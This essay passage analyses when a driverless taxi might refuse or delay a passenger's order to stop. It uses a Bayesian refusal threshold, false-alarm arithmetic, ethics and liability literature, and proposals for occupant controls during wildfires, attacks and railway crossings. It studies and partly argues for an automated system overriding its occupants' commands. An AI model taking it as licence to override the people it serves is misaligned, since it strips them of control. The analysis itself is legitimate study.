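*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine that learns people's preferences will reliably shut down on request. The machine must know what the human has observed, and the human must never ask for a shutdown unnecessarily. A robotaxi meets neither condition. Its cabin camera may show that a passenger looked out of the window, but not what the passenger saw.

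### A threshold for refusing

A rule for refusal can combine these points. Let *p* be the chance that stopping would be disastrous, given both the sensor evidence and the fact that somebody ordered the stop. The car should consider refusing only if:

***p* × loss from a disastrous stop > (1 − *p*) × loss from a wrongful refusal**

The order changes *p*. By Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a probability on new evidence:

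**Odds of disaster after the order** = odds before it × (chance of such an order if stopping is disastrous ÷ chance of such an order if stopping is safe)

Suppose an official warning covers the canyon and a thermal camera detects flames, so the software puts *p*, the chance that stopping would be disastrous, at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Passengers who can see a fire rarely ask to stop beside it. If 5% of them would ask when stopping is disastrous and 20% when it is safe, an order to stop divides the odds by four, to 2.25 to 1, and *p* falls to 69%.

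On a suburban street, barbecue smoke in view of a car's camera triggers a false wildfire alarm. There is no official warning, and real fires are so rare there that *p* is only 0.09% even after the alarm. The passenger's order lowers it to about 0.02%.

The table uses invented losses, measured in extra deaths among two passengers. A disastrous stop causes 0.6 extra deaths, whether in the canyon or on the suburban street. A wrongful refusal causes 0.3 in the canyon, where the passengers may have noticed a fire in the battery or on the road ahead, but only 0.001 on the suburban street.

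| | Wildfire in the canyon | Barbecue smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that stopping is disastrous, after the order | 69% | 0.02% |
| Expected deaths if the car obeys | 0.42 | 0.0001 |
| Expected deaths if the car refuses | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Obeying the order to stop is about four and a half times as dangerous as refusing it in the canyon, but about one-seventh as dangerous on the suburban street.

The four-and-a-half-fold difference may still not justify a refusal, because the probabilities come from the same software whose judgement is in question, and the table leaves out the passengers' liberty. If a company required a tenfold difference, the car would obey even in the canyon. I would want at least that threshold because current monitors perform so poorly.

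Delaying the stop is better than refusing it. If the taxi stops at the gravel car park, a disaster there might cause 0.05 deaths, as in the earlier example, and a 36-second delay might add 0.03 if the passengers were right. Overall, that gives about 0.04 expected deaths, half the figure for refusing, and the passengers still get their stop. Refusing is better only when the car can't reach a better stopping place, or when the places it can reach are nearly as deadly as the road.

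The calculation also depends on who gives the order. A toddler pressing buttons at random is equally likely to order a stop whether or not stopping is safe, so the order leaves *p* at 90%. An adult who panics near flames might be more likely to order a stop when stopping would be disastrous. But a car that cannot reliably tell panic from good reasons should treat the order as if it came from a sensible adult.

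### How often a refusal would be wrong

Most people who order a driverless car to stop want to buy something, feel sick or have seen a friend. Suppose only 10 in a million such orders would lead to disaster. Suppose also that the car has a fire alarm that detects 90% of the disasters and goes off falsely 1% of the time, a lower false alarm rate than any monitor compared earlier achieved, and that the car refuses to stop whenever the alarm goes off.

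| Per million stop orders | Stopping would be disastrous | Stopping would be fine |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 10 | 999,990 |
| Refusals | 9 | About 10,000 |

There would be about 1,100 wrongful refusals for every justified one. Most would annoy passengers and teach them that the stop button is unreliable, but some would happen when a passenger was having a heart attack or trying to escape from someone in the car.

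A second alarm helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were completely independent, requiring both alarms before the car could refuse would leave about 100 wrongful refusals and 8 justified ones. Two cameras would help much less if both could mistake the same barbecue for a wildfire.

Restricting where the car may refuse works better. Suppose it may refuse only inside an area under an evacuation order, where 50 in every 1,000 stop orders would be disastrous. The original alarm would then produce 45 justified refusals and about 10 wrongful ones. However, the car would obey a deadly order given before officials had issued a warning, and warnings are often late.

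A car needs no such alarm at a railway crossing, because its map shows the rails. An exception for crossings is therefore much easier to defend than one for fires.

### What philosophers and the German commission concluded

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, argue that responding to a pedal is not enough to put a car under human control. They use two conditions from earlier work. "Tracking" requires the car's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the car's design or use to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

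They rank reasons by how close they are to the action. An intention to brake now is "proximal", a plan to get home safely is more "distal", and laws and social norms are more distal still. In their sample rule, the car follows the most immediate wish that does not conflict with a more distal reason. The canyon taxi could drive on under that rule, because stopping beside the fire conflicts with the passengers' plan to get home alive.

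In one of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's stories, a driver called John passes a crash late at night and does not want to help. When he presses the accelerator, his car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to get out and assist. They do not recommend this policy, and say other rules could give more weight to individual freedom. John's car also refuses an order to go, so the story is not an example of a car refusing to stop.

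The sample rule works only if the car has correctly identified its passengers' plans. Someone who orders a stop near a fire may no longer want to get home, perhaps because they have seen a neighbour who needs help. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* makes the deeper objection that a system must track considerations that really justify an action, and that tracking the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. By that standard, a car could follow its passengers' stated plan perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

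Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that manual driving should become illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do. They reason that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to endanger others. Anyone who takes the wheel at that point is, in their phrase, the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. They add that a person needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to understand the traffic after a period of inattention.

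Their argument is about takeovers and applies only partly to stop orders. Stopping in an empty car park endangers almost nobody else, but a passenger who stops the car in the only lane out of a burning town endangers everyone behind it. The argument also depends on the car being safer than a human driver, which may not be true in a wildfire.

The German commission was more protective of human choice, though it mostly had drivers in mind. It held that binding commands from a car are incompatible with human autonomy, and compared such cars to a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine. A tired driver, for instance, should keep the right to decide whether to drive. Commission member Christoph Lütge said in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that engineers had told the commission that human intervention makes driving less safe, but he still thought it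 must be possible to switch the automation off.

The commission accepted one exception, for emergencies that leave no time to hand over to a driver. The car may then keep control until it reaches a minimal risk condition. That would support delaying briefly to make a safer stop, but not refusing to stop. The commission also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved, so a passenger would not be free to block other people's escape.

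### Who would be liable

The German commission held the manufacturer and the operator accountable for a driverless car in normal use. A company would therefore have to defend its car's refusal to stop when ordered. It would also have to explain why there had been no warning if the car obeyed a stop order that led to deaths.

Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user who overrules a machine take on the liability, if the user has the authority to do so and consents. This might work for a surgeon using a medical robot, but it is unrealistic for a frightened passenger with a few seconds to decide, and a child cannot meaningfully consent. In *Teen passengers and robotaxis* (Abron, 2026), a trial lawyer asks whether companies can avoid responsibility for foreseeable risks when they knowingly let teenagers ride alone.

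Giving passengers a stop button may expose them to legal risk. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argues in Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks* that a panic button or an option to end the ride gives a passenger some control over the car. In some US states, that might be enough to make a drunk passenger its "operator" after a crash. Waymo replied that passengers would not be responsible for injuries or damage caused by its cars. Koopman thinks a drunk passenger should have no liability, and both he and Widen want legislators to make that law. Until they do, a passenger who knows about the risk might hesitate to press the button in an emergency.

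Sparrow and Howard expect that injured people will eventually sue drivers for negligently taking over from a safer machine, and manufacturers for providing manual controls at all. If they are right, companies will have a financial reason to remove the controls that passengers might need in a fire.

A refusal could also expose a company to a claim of unlawful confinement. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, deliberately keeping people in a moving vehicle against their will can amount to false imprisonment. A company could probably defend a 36-second drive to a car park away from a fire. It would have more trouble defending a four-kilometre drive past several safe places to stop, especially if the car had misidentified a barbecue as a dangerous fire.

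Such a case would depend heavily on the facts, which the two sides may dispute. Waymo and the women in its stopped car, for example, disagreed about whether the women could get out. The German commission wanted cars to record whether the human or the machine was responsible at each moment. A car that may delay a stop should also record when the passenger gave the order, what reason the car announced and how far it then drove.

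## What control should occupants have without a steering wheel?

Occupants should be able to order a stopped car to move, but the automated driving system (ADS) should normally still drive and watch for people in the way. Manual control is worth adding only as a low-speed backup that works from a standstill.

Refusing an order to move is usually less serious than refusing an order to stop, and obeying a bad order to move can injure somebody outside the car. But refusing to move can be just as dangerous when passengers can't safely leave the car on their own. The passengers in the canyon taxi may have nowhere safe to walk to, and a wheelchair user may be unable to get out without help.

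### Six possible controls

The table describes a careful version of each control. Those lower down generally give the occupant more of the driving.

| Control | What the car still checks | What it needs without a network | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Where it can stop within a fixed time | A wired link to the brakes | Pranks, or an attacker stopping the car |
| Spoken or on-screen move order | Collisions, road rules, whether the move is possible | On-board speech recognition and a stored map | Jokes, misheard words, threats against the rider |
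| Choice among checked routes | Each route, before offering it and on the way | Stored refuges and the latest warnings, with their times | Choosing a familiar road over a safer one |
| Permission to cross a kerb or enter a closed lane | People, drops, water, cables, ground clearance | A stored list of limits that occupants may lift | Skipping queues, dodging police closures |
| Low-speed joystick | Collisions and speed | A wired link to the steering and brakes | Theft, play, panic |
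| Stowed or plug-in manual controls | Perhaps only emergency braking | A way to unlock them inside the car | Theft, drunk or unlicensed driving |

An emergency stop should be easy to undo. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop if restarting the machine is slow and costly. It proposes a button that only pauses the machine, which then resumes after a set time or on command. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead expects a stop to hold until somebody explicitly resets it. That is safer for a taxi, because a car that resumed by itself might drive off while a passenger was climbing out. But passengers should be able to reset it with one press inside the car, without having to call the company.

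Spoken orders are quick, and a passenger who cannot see the screen can give them. Tandon and colleagues describe models that connect instructions such as "follow behind the red car" to what the car's cameras detect, though researchers have tested them only in simulated or constrained settings. On Interstate 280, an order to follow the police escort would have been right. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a car may need to check whether an instruction is feasible, lawful and safe. The legal check would need an exception for emergencies, or the car would refuse many orders that would help passengers escape.

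A menu of checked routes lets passengers choose without judging every bend. German law already gives remote supervisors a choice like this, as do the Swiss rules that Kröger and Brettin describe. In the canyon, the screen might offer the gravel car park, one minute away, or the town, nine minutes away, and show that the road was last reported clear 20 minutes ago. Passengers who could see new flames down the valley would choose the car park.

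Permission to cross a kerb or a closed lane can lift a legal or precautionary limit, but not a physical one such as a collapsed bridge. The car should therefore cross at walking pace and stop if it detects a person, a cable or a drop.

A joystick helps when the software cannot find a way round something that a person can see is harmless. *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes a Berlin trial in which a steward had to move obstacles such as parked bicycles or steer the shuttle round them manually. With the joystick limited to 10 km/h, the canyon taxi would reach the gravel car park in under two minutes, but the four-kilometre drive to town would take 24 minutes, and embers might arrive in 15.

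Only full manual controls would allow a long escape after the ADS had failed. They also help other people move the car. SFist's *Two Stalled Waymos Gummed Up Lurie's Chinatown Inauguration Party* (2025) reports that San Francisco police unlocked two stalled Waymos in January 2025 and drove them out of the way. A car with no wheel needs some other way for people to move it. Kröger and Brettin warn that accidental contact with the controls must not end automated driving, which is a good reason to keep them behind a cover.

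### How quickly people can take over

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on people resuming control from automated cars. In one analysis they summarise, covering 520 cases, people took an average of 2.72 seconds from the car's request to their first deliberate steering or braking, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took longer in heavy traffic (3.52 seconds) than in light traffic (2.58 seconds).

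Some people take over the driving much more slowly than average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier work in which takeovers without time pressure lasted between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than 700 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Taking over does not make the car safer immediately, either. Wang and Zhou studied real-road recordings of drivers supervising Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time left before a collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system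 switched off.

The takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, since drivers often step in because a gap is already shrinking. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, while a robotaxi passenger may be asleep in the back or may never have learned to drive. Allowing takeovers only when the car is stopped would remove much of the problem, because the passenger could spend ten seconds looking around before the car moved.

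The car also needs to explain what it is doing while it stops. Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) point out in *What Just Happened?* that a Level 4 car will probably block a driver from intervening during a minimal risk manoeuvre. They thought it was unclear whether drivers would try to intervene anyway, or what would happen if they did.

### What passengers do with a button, and what they ask for

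Many passengers press an emergency button out of curiosity. Nordhoff and colleagues took 119 people on 62 shuttle rides, with the safety steward disguised as a note-taker. Someone pressed the emergency button on 28 of the rides (45%), and the passengers said they wanted to see how the shuttle would react.

The researchers had told passengers that they could press the button, and the shuttle averaged only 10 km/h, so people would probably be more cautious about pressing it in a taxi on a fast road. By contrast, EasyMile, the shuttle's maker, reports in *The road is there to share with driverless shuttles* that nobody pressed the emergency stop during a 10-month trial with passengers and a remote supervisor. EasyMile was reporting on its own product, and neither trial shows how often people would press the button by mistake or as a prank in ordinary service.

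Even if only one trip in 1,000 included a needless press of the button, Waymo's half a million weekly trips would produce 500 unnecessary stops a week. A company could reduce the number by inviting riders to try the button before the car sets off. This would satisfy their curiosity while the car was parked and teach them where the button was.

Occupants may not currently know about the emergency controls they have. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describes an SOS button in an inconspicuous place above the front passenger seat of cars from Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company. The researchers found nothing in the car that explained it. One participant in the study complained that the car sets off after the rider taps "start trip", with no introduction to emergency procedures.

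Riders disagree about what should happen when a car makes an error. In *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis* (2020), 38% said somebody should force the car to stop, while others wanted to reach a human in a control centre. One interviewee planned to get out if the car stopped, and to jump out if it kept driving abnormally. *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers*, a study of shuttle passengers, concluded that riders would feel significantly safer if they could easily reach someone in a control room.

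A ride with staged problems is a better test than an uneventful one. Innovation Salzburg describes an Austrian trial in which 16 people rode in a shuttle with no staff on board and faced a disruptive passenger, overcrowding and a simulated breakdown. The researchers asked them afterwards how safe they had felt. Their answers don't show whether they would choose the right control in a fire, and 16 people are too few to show which controls people would misuse.

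### A fire behind and a closed road ahead

Suppose the canyon taxi has turned round and reaches a row of cones and a "road closed" sign. There are flames behind it, no firefighter is in sight, and the mobile network is down.

A stop button is useless here, and a spoken order to continue would probably fail the lawfulness check. The route menu would work if the car could still reach the gravel car park or other bare ground. Otherwise, the passengers need a way to give the car permission to pass the cones.

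The passengers may not know why the road is closed. Firefighters might have shut it only to incoming traffic, or because a power line has fallen across it. Driverless cars have driven into fallen wires, so the car should not rely on its sensors alone. It could ask the passengers whether they can see flames or cables beyond the cones and, if they see none, go through at walking pace. If the gap between two cones is wide enough but the planning software rejects it, a passenger could steer with the joystick for a few metres, then return control to the car.

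The passengers might be wrong and end up in a second fire. The car should therefore keep looking for somewhere to turn round or shelter after passing the cones, and tell them when it finds a place.

### Attackers in front of the car

In January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco, tried to lift it and threatened to kill the three people inside. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that Waymo's support staff refused to direct the car away while somebody stood nearby. The passengers could not take over, and getting out did not seem safe because the man was trying to open the doors. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted him and the car drove off.

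Passengers should not be able to order a car to drive into a person. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away even if it risked hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. A human driver who feared being killed might be legally justified in doing so, but software cannot reliably distinguish an attacker from a bystander trying to help. If passengers could switch off the collision check, some would use that power against protesters or slow pedestrians.

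A useful move order would tell the car to leave by the first clear gap. The car could reverse, mount an empty kerb or use the opposite lane, and then drive to a police station instead of continuing the trip. It could also plan its route while the attacker was still blocking it, so that it could leave within a second of him stepping aside. A joystick with the same collision check would add little, and a frightened passenger would probably steer worse than the software.

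None of these controls would free a car with people on every side, and the locked doors may then be the best protection. Griffith also interviewed Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo stopped in Los Angeles when five men on e-bikes surrounded it and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

### On the rails

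A car on a railway crossing should move without waiting for anyone's order, but recent cases show why passengers need a backup. In November 2026, a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego with two people inside as the gates came down. They got out, and the empty car reversed through a gate, breaking it and its own rear window. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* attributes this account to a station guard, citing the TV station CBS8. The transit agency is investigating, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

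Breaking the gate was much better than waiting for a trolley. If the car could have reversed a few seconds earlier, the passengers could have escaped danger by ordering it to clear the tracks, without getting out. Getting out was still sensible, because they could not know that the car was about to move. If they had left a door open, the car would probably have stayed on the tracks, since Waymo's cars do not drive themselves with a door open.

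A "clear the tracks" button should let the car choose the direction, and do nothing if the car is already clear. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped between a railway crossing's barrier arm and the tracks. Waymo said that the warning lights had just begun to flash and that braking hard enough to stop before the arm would have risked a collision from behind. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports that the car was more than 2.5 metres from the tracks. If a passenger had been aboard, panicked and ordered the car forward, it could have ended up in front of the train.

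Stored maps can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove along light-rail tracks in Phoenix. The line was less than a year old and the area was under construction, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle*. The passenger got out during one of the car's stops. Landymore's *Video Shows Passenger Bail From Waymo in Path of Oncoming Train* reports that the car drove on, stopped as another train approached on the parallel tracks, and began to reverse. A button that relied only on the map might have done nothing there, so the car would also need to recognise rails with its cameras.

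### A child, or a rider who cannot drive

A 14-year-old alone in the canyon taxi should be able to use the stop button, order the car to move and choose a checked route. None of these requires driving skill, and the ADS would reject any route with a known fire. A joystick is harder to justify, because a company has to assume that some teenagers would play with it. In June 2026, teenagers in Santa Monica sat on the open window ledges of a Waymo in rush-hour traffic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Teens seen hanging out of Waymo in busy SoCal traffic* (2026).

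A four-year-old cannot sensibly choose a route. A parent could approve a plan before the trip, such as having the car drive to a particular fire station if a warning covers the area and nobody answers. The car should store the plan on board in case the network fails.

A blind adult can judge risks as well as anyone but may need the car to describe them. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision participants defined control as having a say in higher-level decisions, not as manual driving. One worried about being trapped by locked doors after a crash. For these riders, spoken route choices and a door release they can find by touch would be more useful than a joystick. A deaf rider would need the same choices on a screen, and someone who cannot speak or use their hands might need a switch fitted to their wheelchair.

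### Conflicting orders, coercion and theft

If one passenger in the canyon wants to stop and another wants to drive to town, the car could drive to the nearest bare ground, stop there and let out anyone who wants to leave. It could then take the others on if the road was still safe. This avoids a majority vote, which would be slow and often tied. The rule works less well if someone is trying to escape from a fellow passenger, so a stop order should open a voice link whenever there is a connection.

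Orders from the police normally outrank those from passengers. In July 2026, Waymo called the police about teenagers who were allegedly drinking and firing water-bead guns in one of its cars. The car waited in a car park until officers arrived, according to Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026). Holding a car like this may be reasonable on an ordinary evening, but it should end if the car park catches fire.

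A car also can't easily tell who is giving an order. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. The test took place under controlled conditions, and recognising a raised hand does not prove that it belongs to a police officer. A car could ask for a code from the emergency dispatcher before moving on an outsider's order, but it should stop, at least briefly, for a raised hand.

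A criminal could also force a passenger to give the order. Limiting emergency moves to short distances and well-lit public places would make them less useful to a kidnapper, though a wildfire might require a longer drive. Theft is a greater concern with the joystick and the stowed controls, so they should stay locked when the car is empty unless an authorised responder unlocks them. Every use should trigger an alert and leave a record.

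### When an occupant's order should be enough

Proposals for giving people authority over machines rely on some combination of urgency, the lack of a remote reply, competence, reversibility and danger to others. Urgency should determine how long the car waits for a remote worker:

**Longest wait for an answer** = time until the danger arrives − time needed to get clear − safety margin

Embers might reach the canyon taxi in 15 minutes, and it needs nine to turn round and drive out. If it keeps three minutes in reserve, it can wait three minutes for an answer. At a railway crossing, US signals normally give at least 20 seconds' warning of a train. If the car needs four seconds to get clear and keeps ten in reserve, it can wait only six. It therefore makes sense to wait up to a minute for Waymo's support staff in the canyon, but not on the tracks.

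A worker's silence should not be enough to unlock every control, because a thief could jam the car's radio. The car should also have some sign of danger, such as a stored fire warning, heat on a thermal camera or a passenger's report. If a worker replies and refuses because there is fire beyond the cones, the car should not be permitted to pass them, but if the worker refuses only for lack of a way to move the car, the passengers should still be able to order it to move.

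Competence matters most for direct control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists a valid driving licence among the requirements for manual override. That requirement suits full-speed controls, but it would exclude many of the people who most need a driverless car. Age is a poor substitute for a licence. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which older drivers took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger drivers took 3.61, and another that found no significant difference. If the control is a joystick limited to 10 km/h, the passenger could be asked to push it left and then right before the car moves. A drunk adult might pass this test, so the collision check would have to stay on.

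Under the guideline on trustworthy AI, developers should justify in detail any restriction on who may use a stop function. A similar rule for orders to move would require a company to explain what risk it was avoiding if it excluded all children or disabled riders.

A reversible move needs less evidence than an irreversible one. A car that rolls ten metres off burning grass onto bare tarmac can usually roll back, but one that enters floodwater may not be able to. A passenger's permission should therefore never be enough to send a car into water of unknown depth.

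Danger to others should limit all of these powers. Under the rule Slavkovik and colleagues propose, passengers could choose a smoky road over a long wait but could not order the car through a line of firefighters. Most evacuation routes fall between these cases, because any moving car might hit someone it fails to detect in the smoke. Driving slowly with the collision check on reduces that risk but cannot eliminate it.

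### Getting out

Passengers should get out only as a last resort on a fast road or near a wildfire, but they should leave immediately if the car's battery is burning, or if the car is on railway tracks and does not move at once. In that second case, they should get off the tracks and then move away from them at an angle, towards the approaching train, so that the train throws the wreckage away from them.

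Leaving the car is usually worse than staying inside when the danger is just outside and the car still gives some protection. This was true in the San Francisco attack, and it is often true when a car stops between lanes of fast traffic. The Australian tests suggest it can also be true when a grass fire is passing, but not if there are flames under the car.

In the canyon, the choice depends on distance. At 5 km/h, passengers could walk the 300 metres to the gravel car park in about four minutes, well before the embers are likely to arrive. Walking the four kilometres to town would take 48 minutes, so they would probably meet the fire in the open. A passenger who can't walk may have neither option. If a car will not move, it should tell passengers how far the nearest refuge is while they still have time to walk there.
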